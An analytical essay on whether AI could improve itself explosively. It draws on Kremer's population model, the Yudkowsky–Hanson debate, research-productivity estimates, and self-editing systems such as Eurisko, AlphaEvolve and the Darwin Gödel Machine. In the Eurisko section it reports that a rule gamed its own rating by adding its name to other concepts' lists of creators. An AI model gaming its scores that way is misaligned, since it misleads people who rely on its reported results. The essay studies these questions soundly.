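Until then the data fit the model fairly well. Population grew by less than 0.001 per cent a year before 10,000 BC, by 0.037 per cent from then to the year 1, and by 0.073 per cent from then to 1600. Across the whole series, annual growth was about half a percentage point higher for each extra billion people. But estimates from before 200 BC rely on archaeology rather than censuses. In the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a commenter who had built a much more elaborate model of the same history said the data were so bad that advanced mathematics might offer no more insight than verbal argument.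 The series also starts with *Homo erectus*, whose brain was much smaller than ours, so the early part doesn't show growth with an unchanged brain.

Kremer's second test compares isolated regions rather than relying on the shape of a curve. When the ice sheets melted about 12,000 years ago, rising seas nearly cut off contact between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and little Flinders Island. If more people find more ideas, the larger regions should have become more technologically advanced, and by 1500 they had. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, with their cities and calendars, and then Australia. Tasmania lacked the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and its people had lost the ability to make bone tools. The population of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated it.

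Kremer calculates that if population made no difference, the four regions that still had people would have only a 1 in 24 chance of falling into this order. That is suggestive, but the regions differed in more than size, including in land quality. The model also badly underestimates the population of the Americas. When Kremer set its one free parameter to match the Old World, it predicted 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas in 1500, whereas the estimate he used was 0.36.

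### A loop that runs through births

In Kremer's model, the whole population searches for ideas, and the ideas it finds allow it to grow. The world had about 4 million people in 10,000 BC and 5.3 billion in 1990, so the number of potential inventors rose more than 1,300-fold. This growth made the population a more powerful optimiser, although its method stayed roughly constant. The inventors seem to be a fixed optimiser with an accelerating product, by Yudkowsky's definition, only if we look at their individual ability, which never improves.

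In Kremer's simple model, a constant population would produce constant exponential growth, so all of the acceleration comes from the extra people and none from ideas becoming easier to find. This matters for the claim that culture shows how far a fixed optimiser can speed up by itself. The growth equation is the same for an optimiser that gains power through numbers and one that gains it by thinking better. If gains through numbers count, human culture had strong feedback for most of its history.

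Yudkowsky's distinction between weak and strong self-improvement still holds in two respects, the kind of feedback and its speed. Each trip round Kremer's loop takes at least a human generation and adds more inventors of the same kind. An AI that improved its own search method would not have to wait for births, and the next version could find ideas that no number of earlier versions would have found. Even so, "weak" is a misleading name for a loop with a λ of 3.

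In the simple model, where β is 0, technology should have grown faster and faster as the population rose, but after the Second World War it didn't. Kremer therefore also fitted a more general version, which the economist Charles Jones had proposed. This gives a β of 0.6 and a λ of 3.6. Progress can still accelerate as ideas get harder to find, as long as the number of people looking for them grows quickly enough.

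### Eighteen times as many chip researchers

Once better technology stopped producing larger families, a positive β became harder to offset. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared research effort with results in a range of industries, products and firms, and found that effort was rising substantially while results per researcher fell sharply. The best-known example is Moore's Law. Doubling chip density at the usual pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

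We can estimate β by counting doublings. The 18-fold increase in researchers is about 4.2 doublings. Over the same four decades or so, chip density doubled about 21 times, at one doubling every two years. Each doubling of density therefore took about 0.2 doublings more researchers than the last, or 15 per cent more, which makes β about 0.2.

Bloom and colleagues estimate that research productivity across the US economy halves about every 13 years. If output per person grows by 2 per cent a year, it rises by 29 per cent in that time, so β is about 2.7. β is much lower for chips because transistor density rose about two-million-fold while research productivity fell 18-fold. As with chess ratings, though, β depends on the unit, and a chip with twice as many transistors isn't necessarily twice as useful.

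A positive β means that steady growth needs ever more researchers. The proportional growth rate is P/A^β, so if A grows by 2 per cent a year and β is 2.7, the number of researchers, P, has to grow by about 5.4 per cent a year to keep the rate from falling. P would have to double every 13 years, which is a 200-fold increase in a century. If P stayed constant, growth would drop from 2 per cent to 1 per cent in about 19 years.

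Rich countries have so far sustained growth by moving a larger share of their people into research, but that share can't rise for ever. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) uses what economists call a semi-endogenous model, in which putting more resources into research raises the level of income, and may raise growth for a while, but doesn't change the long-run growth rate.

### Are ideas really harder to find?

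Economic growth is only an indirect measure of ideas. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) matched patents to records of all US private firms with employees from 1977 to 2021. Spending on research and development had tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed relatively flat, the same puzzle that Bloom and colleagues found. But patents per dollar had risen. A firm that spent 10 per cent more on research obtained about 2.6 per cent more patents in the late 1970s, and about 4.8 per cent more by the 2010s.

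Patents also remained as good a predictor of a firm's growth as before, but the growth not explained by the firm's own patents declined. Fort and colleagues suggest that ideas may now spread less between firms, perhaps because large firms have got better at keeping ideas from rivals. If so, some of the apparent rise in the difficulty of finding ideas actually comes from how the economy uses them.

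Patents are a rough measure too, since many ideas never become patents. Even if they measured ideas accurately, more patents per dollar wouldn't imply that β is zero. In the growth equation, each unit of search adds A^(1−β) to A, an amount that rises with A whenever β is below 1. A chip researcher today adds far more transistors per square millimetre than one did in 1975, but raises the density by a smaller percentage. The patent record is therefore hard to reconcile with a β of 2.7 for ideas, but compatible with a β of 0.2.

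The slowdown looks worse if productivity rises by steady amounts rather than steady percentages, as *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds it does in many countries and periods. With constant research effort, such linear growth would mean a β of 1. Effort has been increasing, so β for productivity would have to be higher.

### More scientists or more time

Yudkowsky agrees that science has not sped up in line with the number of scientists, but attributes much of this to how people work together. In the 2013 report, Yudkowsky argues that human science scales very badly with numbers, and that an extra decade seems to be worth far more than extra scientists. Progress between 1970 and 2010 did not look much greater than between 1930 and 1970, although many more people were working on it. Yudkowsky finds it implausible as a general explanation that each field adds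 scientists exactly as fast as its problems get harder, because politics and competition for funding largely decide how fast a field grows.

Part of the problem, on this reading, is institutional. Scientists exchange ideas slowly, through talk and papers, and Yudkowsky complains that bureaucracies keep adding paperwork as long as nothing threatens their survival. The other part is that many steps in research must happen in order. A hundred biologists can't interpret an experiment before someone has run it. When the steps consist of thinking rather than waiting for cells to grow, a single mind ten times as fast as a person gets through ten of them in the time that ten people may take to get through one.

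*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) lists several barriers of this kind, including fragmented disciplines and larger, more cautious teams. It also lists the growing amount that newcomers must learn before they can contribute, which doesn't fit neatly into either explanation. This burden grows because knowledge accumulates, as it would if ideas were getting harder to find, but it exists only because each human brain has to start from nothing.

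If crowding wastes effort, the earlier estimates of β are too high. Suppose that the power of chip research rises only with the square root of the number of researchers. An 18-fold increase in researchers then increases search only about fourfold, and β is 0.1 instead of 0.2. Counting researchers can't separate difficulty from crowding, because both reduce the number of results per person. A fall in researchers' average ability may also play a part. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites work by Ekerdt and Wu, who attribute about half of the apparent crowding to this fall, since the most able people tend to go into research first.

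The complaint about institutions doesn't easily explain chip-making. Chip companies compete fiercely and have strong reasons to cut waste, yet they too needed 18 times as many researchers. The argument about steps that must happen in order holds up better, because competition can't remove such steps. Yudkowsky's judgement about the pace of science since 1930 is also only an impression, and he admits he knows most fields from a distance.

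### Does culture already improve itself?

Hanson sees culture as more than a product. He called cultures self-enhancing in 1998, and ten years later he made the same point using tools as the example. People use tools to make better tools, and tools can form a cycle in which they help to improve each other. Writing, markets and science all belong to such cycles, because each changed how people found and tested new ideas. Hanson calls an especially productive cycle a storm of mutual improvement. He thinks these storms usually run out quickly, and that at most three in history changed the growth rate of the world economy.

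Hanson's test case was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that his team use computers to build tools that would help them build better tools. In 1968 the team showed an audience of a thousand professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, years before most people had heard of them. Hanson argues that if this kind of self-improvement were enough to put a small group far ahead of everyone else, it should have done so for Engelbart's team. Instead the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up, and its tools don't seem to have made it radically productive even at improving tools. Hanson thinks this is because useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones come from a large community of builders and users.

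Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak. He argued that the important factor is how quickly a competitor's output becomes part of the competitor. A mouse and a text editor help an engineer to write, but they don't improve the engineer's memory, speed of thought or ability to learn. Yudkowsky also explained that a brain is constant in his sense if the rules by which it learns stay the same, even though learning to read changes its connections.

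Hanson has the better case on the narrow question of whether culture feeds back into the process that produces it. Kremer's loop is an example even if one counts only the number of thinkers, and it would be strange if writing and computers had added nothing to what each thinker could do. Yudkowsky needs a different claim, that the brain, which was outside the loop, held back the rest, and this is plausible. Suppose that half of a researcher's work is thinking that no tool can speed up. Then perfect tools for the other half would only double the researcher's output, and λ would fall towards zero as the tools improved. But a better brain might not remove the limit, because experiments, equipment and the many small insights in Hanson's account might then hold research back.

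The most direct evidence would come from giving similar researchers the same problem, some with old tools and others with new ones. This would test Yudkowsky's guess that newer computers would barely speed up Intel's engineers, and it would correct the estimates of β. The calculation for Moore's Law treats a chip designer today as no more effective than one in 1970. If better tools have made each designer four times as effective, total effort has risen 72-fold rather than 18-fold, and β is nearly 0.3.

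Historical population figures offer a rougher check on whether writing, printing and science made people better at finding ideas. If they did, ideas per person should have increased as they spread, beyond the effect of a larger population. Kremer looked for a break in 1800 and could find one only by leaving out the years after 1960, though he thought it plausible that research productivity had risen around 1800. Population figures are too coarse to show which invention was responsible for any increase.

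Neither kind of evidence can show what a better thinker would do with the same tools, because the brain has never changed while everything else stayed the same. AI systems that do research could provide such a case. If laboratories switch to a more capable system without changing the computing power or equipment, and progress speeds up roughly in proportion, then a better brain was the main thing missing from the feedback loop. If progress hardly changes, Hanson's view that improvement depends on the whole economy will look much stronger.

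## Programs that search for better programs

With software, researchers can make comparisons that human history doesn't allow. They can freeze one part of a program, let the program rewrite another, and run the search again. Eurisko, from the early 1980s, could rewrite its own search rules. AlphaEvolve (2025) improves other programs while its language models stay fixed. The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) edits the code around a fixed model, including the code it uses for editing.

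### Eurisko and its self-editing rules

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat built Eurisko as the successor to AM. According to *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, AM rediscovered prime numbers and other mathematical concepts starting only from set theory. Both programs searched with heuristics, or rules of thumb about what to try next. AM's heuristics never changed, but Eurisko's could create and revise other heuristics, including the ones that did the revising.

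Eurisko could do this because it stored its rules in the same form as its other concepts. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the computer with a mind of its own* compares each concept to a box with labelled slots. The box for an energy gun had one slot classing it as both an offensive and a defensive weapon, and another pointing to a box about its firing range. Rules had slots too, including one for their estimated worth. Changing one slot often left a rule that still made sense, whereas a random change to ordinary code usually breaks the program. In Yudkowsky's example, a rule to investigate extreme cases led to a rule to investigate cases close to the extremes.

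Eurisko's best-known success was in Traveller, a science-fiction game whose players design fleets of warships on a fixed budget. Lenat entered descriptions of 146 concepts, from acceleration to beam lasers, and Eurisko tried out fleets in simulated battles. Its fleet of many small, slow, heavily armoured ships won a national tournament in 1981. The organisers changed the rules a week before the next year's contest, but Eurisko designed a new fleet and won again. According to the entry on Eurisko at LessWrong, a web forum, they then told Lenat they would cancel the competition if he entered a third time. Eurisko also had some success designing computer chips.

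Lenat did part of the optimising himself. After every 12 hours or so of computing, he removed rules he thought were bad and rewarded ones he liked. He attributed about 60 per cent of the first win to himself and 40 per cent to Eurisko.

Eurisko did not keep improving on its own. For each new subject, Lenat had to enter many concepts and starting rules by hand. The program could also change its own ratings, which caused trouble. Lenat once noticed that a new rule's rating kept rising although the rule did nothing useful. The rule was finding highly rated concepts and adding its own name to their lists of creators, so it received credit for other rules' discoveries.

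In December 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that Eurisko might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI anyone had built. He considered its loop more closed than that of natural selection or human thought, which makes it strongly self-improving in structure. He argued that it stalled because its changes were either blind or came from simple rules, so each improvement led to too few others. He thought it lacked insight, the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search.

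Hanson replied that anyone who rated Eurisko so highly should take seriously Lenat's own conclusion that AI systems learned slowly mainly because they knew so little. Lenat went on to build Cyc, a huge database of common-sense facts entered by hand, and Hanson found this reasonable.

The two explanations overlap, since insight in Yudkowsky's sense is a kind of knowledge. Later systems support Hanson's emphasis on knowledge, but not Lenat's method of having people enter facts one by one. Language models learned a great deal from ordinary text, and that knowledge now lets them propose sensible changes to programs in many fields.

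We can't conclude much more than this from Eurisko, because so little evidence survives. Lenat kept the code private, and nobody reproduced the results while he was alive. After he died in August 2023, the code for AM and Eurisko turned up in the archives of Stanford's AI laboratory, but later versions he developed at Xerox are probably lost. The well-known accounts describe Eurisko's successes but don't give scores over time, so we can't estimate β or λ, or say exactly when progress stopped.

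### AlphaEvolve's loop

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, keeps the proposer of changes fixed and lets only the proposals evolve. The mathematicians and engineers behind *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describe its loop as one that "mimics natural selection". Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, set out the steps:

1. A person supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change and writes a test that scores any version automatically.
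2. AlphaEvolve picks a parent program from its database, along with other earlier programs to serve as inspiration.
3. It puts these programs, their scores and some instructions into a prompt.
4. A language model proposes edits to the parent.
5. AlphaEvolve applies the edits and runs the new program through increasingly difficult tests, dropping weak candidates early.
6. It stores the new program and its scores, then returns to step 2.

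The database keeps a variety of good programs rather than only the best one, so the search doesn't settle too early on a single approach. In the 2025 version, two of Google's Gemini models proposed the edits. The more capable model produced fewer but better ideas than the faster one.

Each edit draws on what the model knows about programming and on the scores of earlier attempts, unlike a copying error in DNA. FunSearch, an older system from the same laboratory, used smaller models and needed millions of proposals for a typical problem, whereas AlphaEvolve needs thousands. Better models aren't the only reason for this improvement, because the two systems also differ in other ways. But when Novikov and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve with only a small model, its results on matrix multiplication got worse. Results also got worse when they switched off evolution and gave the model the same starting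 program every time.

Part of the optimiser changes during a run. The language model suggests instructions for its own prompts, and AlphaEvolve evolves these in a separate database. Switching off this prompt evolution also hurt performance, so each run has a little feedback, although the models themselves are not updated.

For many mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve evolved search programs instead of solutions. Each program had a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best solution so far. Early programs tended to be good at making large gains from a poor start, and later ones at fine-tuning. The search programs were optimisers, but they worked on the mathematical problem and did not improve AlphaEvolve.

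The best-known result is a method for multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The schoolbook method for two 4 × 4 matrices uses 64 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that uses 48 for matrices of complex numbers, the first improvement in 56 years among methods that also work on larger matrices split into blocks. It saves 2 per cent of the multiplications for 4 × 4 matrices, and about 10 per cent when applied five times over to matrices with 1,024 rows and columns.

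AlphaEvolve also worked on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution in about 75 per cent of cases and beat it in about 20 per cent. Many of the gains were small. For example, it found a way for 593 spheres to touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record. One would expect small gains where people have already searched hard, or where the old record was close to the best possible.

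People still shape the search through the tests they write. *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Google DeepMind's public announcement, reports that the developers could set up most of the mathematical experiments in hours. But the experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. A poor test rewards the wrong programs however good the model is, so the person who corrects the test is part of the optimiser, as Lenat was.

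### How much of the gain returns to the optimiser

AlphaEvolve has also improved the systems that train and run its own models. Google's data centres lose capacity when, for example, a machine runs out of memory while its processor still has room for more work. AlphaEvolve found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources. It also sped up an important matrix-multiplication routine by an average of 23 per cent, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent.

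If we treat that routine's speed as the product and training speed as the optimiser's power, a 23 per cent improvement in the product raised power by 1 per cent. We therefore estimate the feedback exponent, λ, at about 0.05, and it would fall further as the routine improved. The figures imply that the routine took up about a twentieth of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would shorten training by only about 5 per cent.

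If Gemini's training also received its share of the recovered capacity, the two savings together would be worth about 1.7 per cent more computing. If AlphaEvolve's results rose in proportion to its computing, a second round of equally productive work would then save 1.73 per cent instead of 1.7. Each unit of gain would produce only about 0.017 further units. This ratio corresponds to k in Yudkowsky's comparison with a reactor, and it is far below the 1 that a self-sustaining reaction needs.

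This assumes that everyone at Google shares the savings equally. AlphaEvolve needs only a modest amount of computing, so Google could speed it up much more by giving it all the recovered capacity. A search that tests 5,000 programs at 100 computer-hours each uses 500,000 computer-hours. If Google had a million computers, the new scheduling rule would free the equivalent of 7,000, which could run that search in three days. Computing is therefore unlikely to be the main limit. More searches help only if there are more problems that have a reliable automatic test and still leave room for a worthwhile improvement.

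The savings in engineers' time may matter more. According to Novikov and colleagues, tuning the matrix routine used to take engineers several months (weeks, according to the announcement) and took AlphaEvolve days. Either way, the gain on this task is large, but a new model depends on many other tasks, most of which have no simple score. Novikov and colleagues called the gains "moderate" and said these took months to reach the next version of AlphaEvolve.

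Improvements have kept coming since then. Google DeepMind's May update, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), describes the system as a regular tool for designing the company's next AI chips. The system also took two days to find better rules for managing cache, a computer's fast temporary storage, work that had previously taken people months. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced a version for Google's cloud customers, which became generally available in July 2026. These gains are on different problems, so they don't form a single curve. The May update gives no new figure for training time, so we can't tell whether the feedback has grown.

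### A coding agent that edits itself

Unlike AlphaEvolve, which improves whatever program a person gives it, the Darwin Gödel Machine works on its own program. Its name refers to computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 idea of a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), nobody could put the idea into practice until powerful language models arrived. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with testing, which is also how natural selection works.

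They started with a single coding agent, a program that lets a language model read files, write code and run commands. It had two simple tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. The model that did the self-editing, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed frozen throughout. Each round produced one new agent:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
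2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads records of the parent's failures and describes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes that change to a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks, with more tasks if it does well.
5. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The choice of parent favours agents with high scores and few working offspring. For an agent that solves a share α of its tasks and has n working offspring, the weight is

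w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

An agent with no offspring gets a weight of 0.5 if it solves half its tasks and about 0.05 if it solves a fifth. After nine offspring, the better agent's weight also falls to 0.05, so a weaker agent with no offspring has about the same chance of being selected. So a change that looks useless at first can still lead to something better.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks it attempted from SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, compared with 20 per cent for the first agent. On a subset of Polyglot, which has tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14 to 38 per cent. The agents had learned to edit individual lines, make several attempts at a task and use a model to choose among the results.

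Part of the Polyglot gain was luck, because the best agent was chosen as the highest of many noisy scores. When Zhang and colleagues tested the agents on the full benchmark, the first agent still scored about 14 per cent, but the best one scored 30.7 instead of 38, so nearly a third of the apparent improvement disappeared. The rest was real, and there was also some transfer between benchmarks. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, which that run had not used.

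Zhang and colleagues also ran the search with parts of it switched off:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20% | 14% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |
| First agent makes every change | 39% | 28% |
| No archive, so each agent edits the latest working version | 23% | 14% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30% |

When the first agent made all the changes, instead of better agents taking over the editing, the search still achieved about three fifths of the full gain, although its progress soon tapered off. Without the archive, the gain almost disappeared on both benchmarks. The archive and the rule for choosing parents, which people designed and the agents could not edit, therefore mattered at least as much as self-modification.

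The share of new agents that could still edit code is more direct evidence that the optimiser improved. It was 51.3 per cent in the full system, compared with 32.5 per cent when the first agent made every change. The full system therefore produced about 1.6 times as many usable agents per round, during a run in which the best score rose 2.5-fold. Taken at face value, this would make λ about 0.5. But that figure depends on measuring ability by the percentage of tasks solved, and a new agent that can edit code isn't necessarily an improvement.

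The run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. Scores kept rising over the 80 rounds, but Zhang and colleagues left open whether a longer run would have raised them further. Early gains were easier because they deliberately started with a simple agent, which lacked features that engineers already knew a coding agent should have, such as the ability to change one line without overwriting the whole file. The best agent on SWE-bench scored about the same as the best open-source agent designed by people, and lower than the best private ones.

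### Changing the improvement procedure

Most successors have changed how the search works without giving the agents control over it. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that a high-scoring agent isn't always a good parent, a problem the Huxley-Gödel Machine, from October 2025, addresses. It judges an agent by its clade, the biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. The bacteria in Rainey's laboratory faced similar selection between lineages. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a task. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) introduces another successor, which uses a method called comparative evolution.

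One successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine did improve its improvement procedure. In the original system, the step that decides what an agent should change about itself follows instructions that people wrote for coding. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, combined the part that does the task and the part that proposes changes into one program that can edit both. Its score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent in 80 rounds, a gain similar to the original system's.

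The new system did better outside coding, where skill at the task no longer helps with self-editing. In a test of predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, it reached an accuracy of 0.71, while the original Darwin Gödel Machine scored zero. The original reached 0.59 when people rewrote its instructions for the task, which was help the new system had learned to do without. The remaining difference between the two was not statistically significant.

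Zhang and colleagues tested the improvement procedure itself by applying procedures that had evolved on paper review and robot training to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They kept each procedure fixed for 50 rounds and measured how much the best agent it produced had improved. The median gain was zero with the original procedure and 0.63 with the evolved ones. Almost all the benefit came from the procedure. The gain was 0.62 when an evolved procedure was used with the original task program, but only 0.10 when the original procedure was used with an evolved task program.

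Among other things, the evolved procedures gained a record of past scores and a memory for explanations and plans. Later versions could therefore use what earlier ones had stored, which is one of the things writing does for people. For example, one note recorded that a recent version accepted far too many papers, and the next version tightened the criteria.

This is good evidence that a program can get better at improving programs, but the jump from zero looks larger than it was. The first grading agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, not because the model could not grade mathematics. Some of the gain came from fixing the format, though the original procedure usually failed to do that in 50 attempts.

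The advantage also faded in longer runs. When Zhang and colleagues let the procedures keep changing for 200 rounds, the runs that began with an evolved procedure reached 0.64 and those that began from scratch reached 0.61, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The evolved procedure gave the search a faster start but did not clearly raise its final level. The main experiments fixed the model, the tests and the rule for choosing parents, and any of these could have set the limit. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

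### What a frozen model leaves open

| System | What changed | What stayed fixed | Course of the gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko | Designs, rules and rules for changing rules | Starting concepts, which Lenat supplied | Early successes, then a stall |
| AlphaEvolve | Programs and some prompts | Models, selection method and tests | New gains on new problems, no measured acceleration |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's tools and working methods | Model, improvement instructions, archive rules and tests | Rising over 80 rounds, longer runs untested |
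| Hyperagents | The agent and its improvement procedure | Model, choice of parents and tests | Faster start on a new task, similar final level |

In the two newest systems, the model stays frozen, much as the brain stayed unchanged while human culture developed. The agents give it better tools and notes but don't improve the model itself. Zhang and colleagues did, however, try other models in the finished Darwin Gödel Machine agents, keeping the tools the same.

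On the Polyglot benchmark, switching models raised the score about as much as the whole search did. With o3-mini, a small OpenAI model, 80 rounds of evolution raised the agent's score on the full benchmark from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The original agent scored 32.0 per cent when Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced o3-mini, and the evolved tools raised that only to 33.3 per cent. Much of what the search found seems to have made up for weaknesses specific to o3-mini.

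SWE-bench gave the opposite result. Replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not improve the first agent, which scored 19 per cent instead of 20. With the evolved tools, the newer model scored 59.5 per cent, compared with 50 for the older one. The better model helped only once it had better tools, which fits Hanson's view that improvements depend on one another. The Polyglot result fits Yudkowsky's view that the thinker limits the rest. Whether the model or the tools were the bottleneck depended on the task and the starting point.

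If gains level off while the language model is frozen, they may resume once the model improves. Rising scores with a frozen model also don't show that progress would accelerate if the loop were closed, with the improved agent helping to make a better model. Neither the Darwin Gödel Machine nor its successor, Hyperagents, tried this. Zhang, Hu and colleagues imagined agents that rewrite their own training code, but left this for later because training a model takes so much computing. On a smaller scale, Surina and colleagues built a system that keeps training its language model while the search runs. Novikov and colleagues say that the benefits of this approach at AlphaEvolve's scale still need investigation.

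Even in a fully closed loop, the search would often have to wait for the next model. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced a new agent about every four hours, so it could produce roughly 500 during a three-month training run and might run out of useful changes to tools well before the end. How much sooner the next model arrives, and how much better it is, depends on how much the evolved tools help with training. In one measured case, AlphaEvolve cut training time by 1 per cent, which would end a 100-day run one day early.

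## AI systems doing AI research

The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote the tools around a language model but did not change the model itself. AI companies now go further by using each model to help design, train and debug the next. People still direct the work, so AI is only partly improving itself, but this is the closest yet to the process that Yudkowsky compared with evolution.

### How better software becomes more labour

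Suppose that a company's chips can run 100,000 copies of an AI researcher. If someone finds a way to run the same model with half the computing, the same chips can run 200,000. The amount of AI labour is therefore

L = C·A

where C is the computing power available for research and A is the efficiency of the software. In Ord's version of the growth equation, λ is 1 if 200,000 copies achieve twice as much as 100,000, and lower if they duplicate one another's work.

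The letter r has two meanings in this literature. Ord uses it for the exponent on A in the growth equation, 1 + λ − β. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use it for the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles, which corresponds to λ/β. The two numbers usually differ, but both equal 1 when λ equals β, so they give the same threshold for an asymptote.

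Eth and Davidson concluded from past improvements in algorithms that feedback could outrun diminishing returns. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025) put λ/β between 0.4 and 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9. If λ is 1, these figures convert as follows:

| λ/β | β | Exponent on A | Growth with fixed computing power |
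|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.5 | −0.5 | slows, as t^0.67 |
| 1.2 | 0.83 | 1.17 | vertical asymptote |
| 1.9 | 0.53 | 1.47 | vertical asymptote |
| 3.6 | 0.28 | 1.72 | vertical asymptote |

The central estimates lie above the threshold, but the full range runs from dwindling gains to a very sharp explosion. The ratio also doesn't determine λ and β individually. A ratio of 1.2 is just as compatible with a λ of 0.5 and a β of 0.42.

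### The computing bottleneck

Researchers test most ideas about AI by training models, so an AI system doing research can't make progress while it waits for a free chip. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses a simple model in which labour and computing for experiments matter equally, so research power rises with the square root of each. If better software doubles the labour while the chips for experiments stay the same, research power rises by only 41 per cent, and λ is ½ instead of 1.

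That could decide whether an explosion happens. With λ halved, a ratio of 1.2 becomes 0.6, and software efficiency grows as t³ with no asymptote. Even a ratio of 1.9 becomes 0.95, just below the threshold of 1. The correction applies to estimates from years when researchers and their chips increased together, but not to estimates that already allow for scarce chips.

More efficient training would restore some of the lost feedback. A company that can train a model of a given ability with half the compute can run twice as many experiments at that level. But if ideas have to be tested on a model as large as the newest one, and that model always takes up the same share of the company's chips, the number of such tests doesn't change.

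In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) found that the answer depends on how labour and computing combine. They fitted two versions of a model to data from four AI companies between 2014 and 2024. In the basic version, labour could substitute for computing. In the version that allowed for the growing size of the leading AI models, the two were complements, so more of one was of little use without more of the other. Ten years of data from four companies is too little to tell which version is right.

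### Longer tasks

The first sign that progress has quickened comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. It measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models have since reached 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

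A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase a year, compared with roughly threefold before 2024. Most of this speed-up already appeared in the original version of the measurements, which had a doubling time of four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A steady doubling time is also compatible with a fixed optimiser whose β is 0, or with a growing research effort that offsets a higher β.

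Models have improved most where a computer can check the answer. METR asked models to design new evaluations, but its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Choosing a research direction is more like these tasks than like fixing a program that fails a test.

### A break in the loss record

A language model first learns by predicting text, in a stage called pretraining. Its loss measures how poorly it predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that most other AI techniques only harness the intelligence that pretraining creates. Pachocki also published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of the company's own code.

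*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed this record of 13 models for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and then about seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year. Loss is a logarithm, and its exponential, perplexity, is roughly the number of equally likely continuations the model is choosing between. If the logarithms are natural, perplexity fell by about 2 per cent a year before the break and about 14 per cent a year after it. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the computing and data used in training, would have suggested a slowdown.

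That looks like the clearest acceleration in any of the 2026 data, but it has an ordinary explanation. Forum user gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If OpenAI fixed its training problems, applied two years of unused ideas and then used computing power it already had, loss would have fallen quickly even if AI had contributed nothing. A speed-up of this kind should fade once the unused ideas run out, whereas one caused by AI improving AI research should continue.

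The flat part of the record supports this explanation. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years later. OpenAI's models improved a great deal in those years, mainly through later stages of training. The most important of these is reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models with about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

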